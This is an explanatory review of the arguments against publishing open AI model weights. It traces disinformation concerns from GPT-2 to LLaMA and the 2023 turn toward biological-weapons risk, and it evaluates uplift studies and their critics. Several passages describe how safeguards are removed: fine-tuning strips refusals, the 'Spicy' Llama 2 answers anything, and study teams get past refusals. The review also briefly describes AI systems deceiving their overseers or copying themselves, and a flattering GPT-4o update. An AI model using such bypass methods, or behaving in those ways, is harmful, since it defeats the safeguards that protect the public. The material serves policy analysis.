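# Biological and other risks in arguments against releasing open AI model weights

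## What open weights are, and how to tell which risk carries an argument

An AI model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, consists largely of numbers called parameters or "weights", which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. A model has open weights if anyone can download its weights and run or modify the model, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and the training data. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples.

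Opponents of publishing the most capable models have at different times cited disinformation, sexual abuse imagery, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. Each danger needs its own evidence, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Readers therefore need to know which danger an argument against release depends on, and this may be unclear in a document that lists all five.

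### What publication changes

A company can let people use a model without publishing its weights. It can offer the model only through an application, as Midjourney does with its image generator, or accept requests from customers' own software, as Anthropic does with Claude. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, without giving them the weights. In each case, every request passes through machines the developer controls.

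Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: more people can get them, users can alter them more freely, users can run them on their own hardware, the developer can't withdraw them, and the developer can't observe how people use them.

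A developer cannot monitor people who run downloaded weights on their own computers, because they send it no data. With a hosted model, the developer can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Local use appeals to hospitals and banks in large part because confidential data never leaves the building, but it also lets criminals hide their activity from the developer.

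Releasing a model's weights makes its safeguards removable. Some safeguards are filters outside the model that screen requests and answers, and a user with the weights can run the model without them. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can undo these. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They argue that someone with enough data and effort can remove any safeguard, so tamper resistance can only make removal more laborious. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Closed models are vulnerable too, since users can sometimes get past their refusals with carefully worded prompts, and attackers can exploit fine-tuning services.

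Developers also cannot recall open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI had no such option with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but existing copies remain in use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. This is a reason for care before releasing any capable model, but not a reason to fear one harm more than another.

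Publishing a model's weights does not make it equally usable by everyone. The largest open models need expensive hardware and skilled staff to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

People often call all open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also requires the code and information about the training data, under legal terms that the organisation approves. Llama doesn't qualify, because Meta restricts its use by licence and withholds the training code. This distinction matters less for misuse than it does to programmers, because somebody who wants to misuse a model needs the weights but not the training data, and a licence stops only people who respect it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations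 that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it.

### The harms in question

Biological misuse means using a model to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Many documents group it with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (together, CBRN), although the four require different materials and skills. Cyber offence means using a model to help find and exploit software flaws, write malware, or attack computer systems such as those that run power grids.

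Disinformation is the production of false or misleading content, often in bulk. Persuasion is the use of a model to shift people's beliefs or behaviour, for instance before an election. Abuse imagery includes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Loss of control is a danger from the AI system itself, which might pursue goals that nobody intended, deceive the people who oversee it, or copy itself to other computers.

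### Uplift and marginal risk

Suppose a locksmith teaches people over the telephone to open a common type of front-door lock, and hangs up on callers who sound like burglars. The lesson cuts the time a beginner needs to open the door from an afternoon to ten minutes, and that improvement is its uplift. The locksmith then prints the lesson as a leaflet and leaves copies in the street. The marginal risk of the leaflet is the burglary it adds to what the telephone line, library books and online videos already make possible. However good the lesson is, the leaflet adds little if burglars could already pass themselves off easily as locked-out householders, but it may add a great deal if the locksmith usually detected them.

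In this analogy, the telephone line stands for a closed model with safeguards, and the leaflet stands for open weights. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause a given harm, compared with not having the model. Marginal risk is the risk that open weights add beyond closed models and existing tools such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 review, recorded a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for openness.

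The result of a risk assessment depends heavily on its baseline. OpenAI's safety framework measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the non-profit METR. That baseline does not change when other companies release new models. An assessment of marginal risk includes those releases in its baseline, so each new model faces a laxer test than the one before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these small increments can add up. Ten releases that each raise the chance of some harm by 5% over its previous level raise it by about 63% in total, even though a reviewer might have found no reason to stop any one of them.

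### Five signs of weight

Most documents about the release of weights mention several harms. Five signs help to show how much weight the authors give to each:

1. They name it.
2. They put it first, or give it the most space.
3. They test for it.
4. They attach a threshold to it.
5. It changes what they release.

Of the twelve developers' safety policies in METR's December 2025 comparison, eleven name biological risks. Eleven also name cyber risks, if the "malware" in the policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer, is counted. Two name persuasion or manipulation, and one names child sexual exploitation. These counts set biological and cyber risks apart from the other misuse risks but can't rank the two against each other.

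The order in which a document lists risks and the space it gives each one are a little more evidence of which risk carries its argument. A list may put biological risk first only because it is alphabetical, since "biological" and "CBRN" both come before "cyber". The order may mean something when it isn't alphabetical. The coding-model developer Magic, for example, lists cyber offence first and biological weapons last, and includes biological weapons only as a potential concern.

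Testing takes money and specialists, so a developer that tests for a harm has done more than mention it out of courtesy. But developers also test what they know how to test. It doesn't take a laboratory trial to show that an image generator can produce sexual pictures, so the lack of one is poor evidence that the developer thought the harm unimportant.

A capability threshold is a developer's advance commitment to take a specified action if a model can do a specified thing. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat must have strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. Even an important threshold may not affect a particular release. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned the model for harmful use and reported that it stayed below the company's high-capability thresholds. A severity threshold, by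 contrast, counts only harms above a stated size, measured for instance in deaths or money, so it can exclude a common but smaller harm before anyone has tested for it.

A change in what a developer releases is the strongest sign of which risk carries an argument, but also the rarest. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release because of its cyber capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites this as an example of a high threshold being applied. Anthropic was not proposing to publish the weights, however, so the decision is direct evidence about access to a closed model and only indirect evidence about open ones. Companies also have commercial reasons to hold models back, so the stated reason may not be the only one.

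The signs can point to different risks within a single document. Suppose a company publishes a twenty-page note on releasing a new model that handles text and images. The introduction lists all five harms in one sentence. Because an election is near, the note opens with disinformation and spends six pages on it. The company has run trials on biology and cyber offence, but it has set a threshold only for biology, and the model falls below it. In the cyber trial, the model found serious flaws in widely used software, so the company delays releasing the weights for ninety days so that maintainers can fix the flaws. It also permanently removes the image generator because of the risk of abuse imagery, which it explains in a single paragraph on page seventeen.

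| Harm | Named | First or most space | Tested | Threshold | Changed the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, not reached | No |
| Cyber offence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, ninety-day delay |
| Disinformation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Abuse imagery | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, image generator withheld |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The company would release the same thing on the same day if the note said nothing about disinformation or biology. A journalist who skims the note will still report that the company fears disinformation, and a policy analyst who collects thresholds will file it under biology. Removing a risk from an argument and checking whether the decision changes is probably the best single way to tell whether the argument depends on that risk. But the test covers only the current decision, and the biological threshold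 might well stop the company from releasing its next model.

Real documents show similar splits. Tse and colleagues set "red lines", meaning outcomes they regard as unacceptable, for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. But they leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights aggravates it. Their framework therefore treats loss of control as a leading danger but not as a reason to withhold weights.

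### Why counting does not settle the question

There appears to be no published count of how many documents cite each harm as the reason for withholding, delaying or restricting weights. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses a language model's ratings of how fully each of 684 US federal documents on AI covers 24 risks. The documents had activity between January 2020 and January 2026, and some are in force while others are only proposals.

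Disinformation, grouped with surveillance and mass influence, appears in 130 of the documents, and 50 of those treat it in detail. A class that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appears in 112, and 48 of those treat it in detail. Toxic content, which includes CSAM, and AI that pursues its own goals each appear in 38, with detailed treatment in 17 and 10 respectively. The ranking depends on the measure used. Disinformation appears in more documents than the weapons class, but toxic content has the highest share of mentions that go into detail of all 24 risks, at 45%, compared with 43% for weapons and 38% for disinformation. The documents concern AI in general and pay no special attention to open weights.

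The categories are a more serious obstacle. Hung and colleagues use a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, which puts malware and biological weapons in one class, so their counts can't be used to determine whether biology or cyber comes first. The scheme also splits up abuse imagery, putting CSAM under toxic content and humiliating sexual pictures under fraud and targeted manipulation. A smaller problem is that Hung and colleagues' appendix swaps the definitions of the fraud and weapons classes. If the language model used those definitions, the weapons class would have 160 mentions, not 112. Anyone counting cyber separately would still have to decide whether "CBRN" counts as biology when a document goes on to discuss only chemical weapons.

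The choice of documents can determine which risk appears most prominent. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists scams, disinformation, non-consensual deepfake imagery and support for cyberattacks as examples of the malicious use of open models. It does not list biological weapons, but almost all the developer policies in METR's set cover them. A sample heavy in company frameworks will therefore make biology look dominant, while one heavy in writing on present-day misuse may contain little about it.

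Finally, much of what gets counted is boilerplate. Authors borrow lists of risks from one another, so ten documents with the same list may reflect one judgement copied nine times. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which used a language model to rate documents, found that the model tends to rate them as covering a risk when they only use general governance vocabulary, and it advises readers to treat the scores as indicative. Hung and colleagues correct for some of this by distinguishing mentions from detailed coverage, but even a detailed passage may not have changed any release.

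## Disinformation, spam and abuse: the reasons given from GPT-2 to the LLaMA leak

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, but declined to publish the full version. AI magazine editor Hugh Zhang wrote in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that no AI laboratory had previously withheld its work on safety grounds. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit.

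### GPT-2: a nine-month delay

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving away passwords or money). Because of these concerns, OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights, training code and dataset. The announcement mentions biotechnology once, alongside cybersecurity, as a precedent for caution because both fields have long debated what to publish. It does not suggest that GPT-2 could help anyone make a pathogen.

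OpenAI knew that other groups could build a model like GPT-2. It hoped to limit who did so first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences, but admitted it was not sure that withholding the full model was the right decision. It then published the model in stages: a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November (Synced, 2019). (OpenAI first listed the smaller three as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Between stages, outside partners studied the larger versions.

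The partners found that GPT-2's output could deceive people. In research that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

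OpenAI reported in November that it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or instances of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI gave several reasons for then publishing the full GPT-2 model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which was the reason OpenAI (2024) gave when it looked back five years later. Readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Withholding the model was also achieving less, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI also wanted to give the field an example of a completed staged release.

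The credibility argument is weaker than it looks. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than the August version but 0.84 higher than the May version, which scored 6.07. Each increase looked small when compared only with the previous stage, a problem with moving baselines that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes. Still, the delay was short, and OpenAI had said in advance what might change its plans, including malicious use of the August model.

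### GPT-3: control and revenue

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, lists similar worries: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays and pretexting (inventing a story to win somebody's trust). But this time OpenAI was also selling access to the model, which it offered through a paid interface in June 2020.

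OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. First, sales would help pay for its research. Second, the models were so large that few organisations could afford to run them. Third, a hosted service would let it respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to be harmful.

The second reason explains why a hosted service was useful, but OpenAI could have offered one and published the weights too. The first and third reasons count against publication, because a rival could have hosted a published GPT-3 and taken OpenAI's customers, and a spammer could have run it without being monitored.

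The safety argument had also become more general. In 2019 OpenAI had pointed to fake news and spam. In 2020 it argued that nobody could predict what people would do with the model, so it was safer to keep control of access. Its rules for customers named particular harms, including harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grass-roots support). But the announcement's case for a paid interface rested on revenue and the risk of unforeseen misuse, and did not depend on those particular harms.

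From then on, safety and revenue were both reasons for the same policy, and the documents can't show which mattered more to OpenAI. The two motives are easier to separate for GPT-2, because the paid interface was the company's first product and it had no sales to protect in 2019. Commercial pressure can also favour openness. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing, at a time when DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead.

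### Other models held back, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's withholding of GPT-3 was part of a wider trend. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reviewed model releases since 2018 and found that developers closed or limited language models more often after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed fairly open, while large companies tended to keep their most powerful ones closed. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property, as well as misuse, as reasons for withholding the code and technical details that would let others replicate a model.

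Disinformation remained the standard example of misuse. A risk survey led by DeepMind, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), listed cheaper disinformation campaigns first among malicious uses, followed by fraud and impersonation. It mentioned weapons only in an item about generating computer code. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers valued hosted access partly because a company could prevent large-scale misinformation by limiting how much text each user generated. They also acknowledged that restricting models to a few organisations shuts most people out of the technology.

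But two developers that restricted models in 2022 relied heavily on a different concern, the models' biases. Google Research withheld the image generator described in *Imagen*. The paper cites unspecified misuse and, at greater length, the stereotypes the model learned from its training data. Meta published most of its OPT language models but gave the largest, with 175 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that this model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did. They called the technology premature for commercial use and wanted researchers to measure its limitations first. Neither paper gives a commercial reason for the restriction, though there may have been one.

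### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

Meta tried the same arrangement in February 2023 with LLaMA, a more capable language model that approved researchers could download. About a week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, and copies spread. Solaiman had warned in February that restrictions on who could download a model were unreliable, because researchers share files within their own circles. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quoted the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts".

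On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their opening sentence lists the harms they feared from LLaMA:

1. spam
2. fraud
3. malware
4. privacy violations
5. harassment
6. "other wrongdoing and harms"

Later in the letter, the senators add pornographic deepfakes, obscene material involving children, self-harm and antisemitism. The letter does not mention biology, chemical weapons or loss of control. More surprisingly, the senators' own list omits disinformation, and the word "misinformation" occurs only in a quotation from Meta.

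The senators accepted that open models help researchers find and fix flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI. They objected that a developer can update a central service when people abuse it, while a leaked model stays available to criminals permanently. As evidence, they asked ChatGPT and LLaMA to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. But most of their examples of real abuse involved other models: deepfakes from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and malware, phishing and fraud from ChatGPT, a closed model.

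They asked Meta nine questions, including what risk assessment it had done, whether it had considered a hosted service, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to publish. They did not ask it to stop releasing models.

### Which harms carried the arguments

The table applies the signs of weight from the previous section. Biological weapons are in none of these lists of harms.

| Document | Harm put first | Tests | Threshold | Effect on release |
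|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Misleading news | Credibility surveys, extremist fine-tuning, detection | None | Nine-month delay |
| OpenAI on GPT-3, 2020 | Misinformation | Whether readers could tell its articles from human ones | None | Paid access only, partly for revenue |
| Google on Imagen, 2022 | Unspecified misuse | Internal checks for social bias | None | No release |
| Meta on OPT, 2022 | Bias and toxicity | Hate speech, stereotype and toxicity benchmarks | None | Largest model for researchers only |
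| Senators on LLaMA, 2023 | Spam | A prompt for a fraudulent letter | None | None, as the weights were already public |

GPT-2 is the clearest case, because the fear of deceptive and abusive text was OpenAI's only stated reason for delaying the release. The senators' letter mentions spam first, but fraud is probably more important to its argument, since fraud is the subject of its demonstration and comes up again in two of its questions.

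Nobody had set a threshold, but OpenAI came closest in August 2019, when it estimated that a working detector of synthetic text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI published the model that November, although its own detector fell well short of that accuracy.

Biology may be absent from these arguments partly because the early models were so weak. Hugh Zhang pointed out that in one of OpenAI's showcase samples, GPT-2 named a unicorn after its distinctive horn, then gave it four horns in the next sentence. Developers had little reason to test whether such a model could help with a pathogen.

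### Whether the flood came

Days after the LLaMA leak, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that evidence for the feared wave of malicious text was missing. Slightly weaker open models had been available for years, yet Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented malicious use outside one research study. They thought it unlikely that such use had gone unreported, because plenty of other misuse had come to light, such as bot-written student essays and submissions to a science-fiction magazine. People who only want to save time in this way don't need an open model.

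They also doubted that cheap text would help criminals much. Writing lies is a small part of the cost of an influence campaign, and a spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. They took no position on whether developers should publish models, but said people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use over the next few months.

The senators' letter, written three months later, provides early evidence for that test. Its examples of how people had used LLaMA were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew after it gave wrong and troubling answers. Neither is the kind of attack Ladish had predicted.

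Malicious use did turn up afterwards. *Hey, fellow humans!* (Thomas, 2023) described a campaign against pro-Ukraine Americans that used ChatGPT, a closed model. It came to light when an account replied to a tweet from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a chatbot's refusal that cited OpenAI's rules. OpenAI later reported that it had worked with Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers who were using its hosted models, and noted that it could not have done so if they had been running the weights themselves. These cases show that closed models can be abused, but the public record is skewed towards them, because an operation that runs an open model without refusals posts no refusals by mistake and leaves no log with the developer.

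The 2024 elections were a larger test of these fears. Lawfare notes many cases of foreign actors using generative AI to influence the US presidential election, but also several analyses that found the fears largely overblown, because most falsehoods still came from cheap video edits, memes and manipulated headlines. This fits the critics' view that AI mainly makes disinformation easier to produce, and that producing it was never the main obstacle. Meanwhile, evidence of what open models could do has grown stronger. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from the NATO-linked research centre StratCom COE, tested eight language models, found all of them exploitable, and reported an 80% success rate in turning open models to disinformation by removing their safety constraints. Like the Middlebury propaganda in 2019, this result shows capability and doesn't measure how many people such text has deceived.

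This record counts against the prediction that open text models would cause a flood of harmful text, but the conclusion is less certain for open models than for closed ones because their misuse is harder to observe. It also applies more to mass-produced text than to one-to-one conversation, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought was the greater danger and which recent persuasion experiments address.

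In 2019, Hugh Zhang had made a different objection, which would hold even if the flood had come. He divided dangerous technologies into deceptive and destructive ones. Deceptive technologies lose much of their power once the public knows about them, as photo editing did, so he wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-2, if necessary after a short delay. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never been so dependent on social media. Public awareness also does little to help someone whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake, which can humiliate them even if every viewer knows it is false. Zhang thought that society had no choice but to restrict both materials and knowledge for destructive technologies, such as viruses engineered in a laboratory.

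## How biological weapons became the leading reason in 2023

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta on 6 June 2023 about the dangers of LLaMA. Their list began with spam and fraud and did not include biology. Less than five months later, Vice President Kamala Harris warned in a speech of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Between those dates, a handful of researchers and one AI company made biological weapons a leading argument for caution about publishing weights, with cyberattacks usually the next concern.

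### June to November 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described the experiment that later papers cited most. In a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), three groups of three or four people without graduate training in science had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, Google's Bard and several others, including some open models. The chatbots named four viruses of concern and outlined how someone might obtain them. The chatbots refused only occasionally, and two groups got past those refusals with well-known tricks.

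Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified any. They did not think a chatbot could yet guide a novice to a reliable pandemic, mainly because the public literature does not reveal which viruses would cause one. In their classroom exercise, no group worked with a search engine alone, so the results can't show what the chatbots added. They described the exercise as qualitative and not a rigorous experiment. The paper recommended outside testing of new models, removing dangerous papers from training data, and screening all orders for synthetic DNA. It did not argue against open weights.

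On 25 July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified about biological weapons before the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. He said that some steps in making them need knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could supply part of it, though unreliably. He expected a substantial risk that models without proper safeguards would supply the rest within two to three years. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he also saw an existential risk from AI, but in the longer term. Blumenthal also asked about election misinformation at the hearing, according to his office's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

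Amodei was drawing on a red-teaming project, in which testers play the attacker, that Anthropic described the next day in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Over six months, biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous biological information out of Anthropic's model. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, a report for the news site Semafor, identified the contractor as Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with internet access alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but growing fast.

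Anthropic published no data because it considered the details highly sensitive. It also listed a comparison with search engines among the experiments it wanted to run, so outsiders can't be sure what its claim about the internet was based on. Anthropic had found that changes in training and filters reduced harmful answers, but it suspected that bad actors could get around these measures by adapting open-weight models once sufficiently capable ones were released.

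In September 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, at least at first. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, with co-authors at many others. Its main concern was "extreme risks", meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Its examples began with biological and chemical weapons, followed by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then targeted misinformation and surveillance. Ordinary spam, which had worried OpenAI in 2019, would not meet that definition. Seger and colleagues granted that existing models had arguably not reached this level of risk and that openness had so far done more good than harm. They ran no biological experiment of their own.

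The first experiment focused on open weights came in October. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, gave 17 people one to three hours with two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one, nicknamed "Spicy", that outside developers had fine-tuned to answer anything. The participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They posed as bioterrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers told them to make their malicious intent obvious, in order to imitate a future model whose safeguards caught every malicious request. The researchers chose a virus that they thought had about a 95% chance of failing to spread today, since most people have some immunity to its descendants.

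The safeguarded version nearly always refused, and the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. Creating the Spicy version cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million to train Llama 2. No participant obtained all the necessary information, though one came very close. Again, no group had only a search engine, so the experiment measures the effect of removing refusals but can't show that the model was more useful than a library. Gopal and colleagues answered that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere, only that a model makes it easier to find and understand, and that this ease changes what people attempt. They wanted developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, to be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set number of casualties or amount of damage, and to carry insurance for it, but they didn't propose a ban.

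Harris spoke on 1 November, two days after the White House issued Executive Order 14110 on AI. Matsakis wrote that by then people had repeatedly cited AI-assisted bioweapons as a reason for caution about open models.

### The controlled studies of January 2024

Two studies that included the missing control group appeared within days of each other. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the US research institute RAND, tested whether language models help people plan such attacks. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios, one involving a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two had the internet and a language model. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

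Plans from teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large (p = 0.64). No plan reached a satisfactory score. Team membership seemed to matter more than access to a model. Of three extra teams, two with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last, while one skilled at getting around refusals came first of all fifteen. But that team's success in biology seems to have come from diligent reading of academic papers. Its plan also skipped the formal scoring discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores.

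One of the two models refused so many questions that the teams using it went back to Google. An open model stripped of its refusals would not have hindered them, so the RAND result is weaker evidence about open weights than about models with working safeguards. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, raised the concern that RAND may have overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, since the study looked only at planning.

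OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. OpenAI randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and gave them five research tasks covering the stages from idea to release. The experts who received GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse requests. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but OpenAI noted that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. The experts may have gained more because their model did not refuse or because they made better use of its answers, and the study's design can't separate these explanations.

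| Study | Participants | Search-only group | Refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | Three groups of 3–4 | No | Few, easily bypassed | Four viruses named, routes outlined |
| Gopal and colleagues | 17 people | No | Kept in one version, removed in the other | Nobody got everything, one came close |
| Mouton and colleagues | Twelve main teams of 3 | Yes | In place | 0.22 points lower with a model, not significant |
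| OpenAI | 100 people | Yes | Removed for experts | 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) higher, not significant |

To measure the marginal risk of open weights, a study would have to compare an unrestricted open model with both a search engine and a safeguarded closed model. Gopal and colleagues came close to making the comparison with a safeguarded closed model, and OpenAI's study of experts came close to making the one with a search engine.

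The evidence available in 2026 points to more uplift than these studies found. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some help in a small controlled study, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users. Neither finding shows whether Amodei's forecast came true, because someone with a better plan or better guidance may still be unable to make a working weapon.

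### An audit of the citations, and the replies

In the autumn of 2023 a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, checked the biological citations in Seger and colleagues' paper and posted the results as *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn argued that bioweapons are a reason to restrict open models only if the models provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere and lack of information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. For example, a textbook on atomic physics does little to help someone build a nuclear bomb if they have no refined uranium.

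1a3orn found no citation that established either point. Some gave background on chemistry software or on risks unrelated to language models. Anthropic's statements were the best, but they rested on data that nobody outside the company could see. Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 as evidence that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds, but according to that documentation, the compounds were publicly available online. They also cited Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which left open whether language models teach such topics better than search engines do. The remaining evidence was the MIT classroom exercise. An overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and a statement from a meeting on biosecurity also relied on it, so several documents that looked independent rested on the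 same uncontrolled one-hour exercise.

The main reply was that the argument concerned future models. Readers pointed to a footnote in which Seger and colleagues said they did not claim that existing models were already too risky. A co-author of the Gopal study accepted that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous, and that it didn't show that current open models increased the risk from non-experts. The co-author stood by the claim about later models, arguing that a language model works like a cheap expert tutor, and asked whether the sceptics would bet that such models would have almost no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years. One of Seger's co-authors also thought the criticism of the biological literature was valid.

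1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the distinction between current and future models, but replied that the paper itself was unclear about it. The paper declines in the footnote to predict how risky the next generation will be, but states in the main text that it is prudent to assume this generation could pose extreme risks.

In the second reply, an employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation to which several of both MIT papers' authors belonged, explained that researchers in the field often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, such as realistic routes to a pathogen. The employee acknowledged that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants a law passed on secret evidence should make the rest of their reasoning unusually easy to check.

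The audit shows that these papers are not good evidence of uplift in 2023. It does less to weaken the forecast about later models, which could be right even if Llama 2 was no more useful than Google. But experiments on earlier models give that forecast little support, as 1a3orn also noted. The case against open weights in particular is also weakened because many of the questions a novice would ask a tutor are innocent laboratory questions, which a closed model will answer too. The Gopal co-author thought that safeguards and customer checks on hosted models could still deal with much of the danger.

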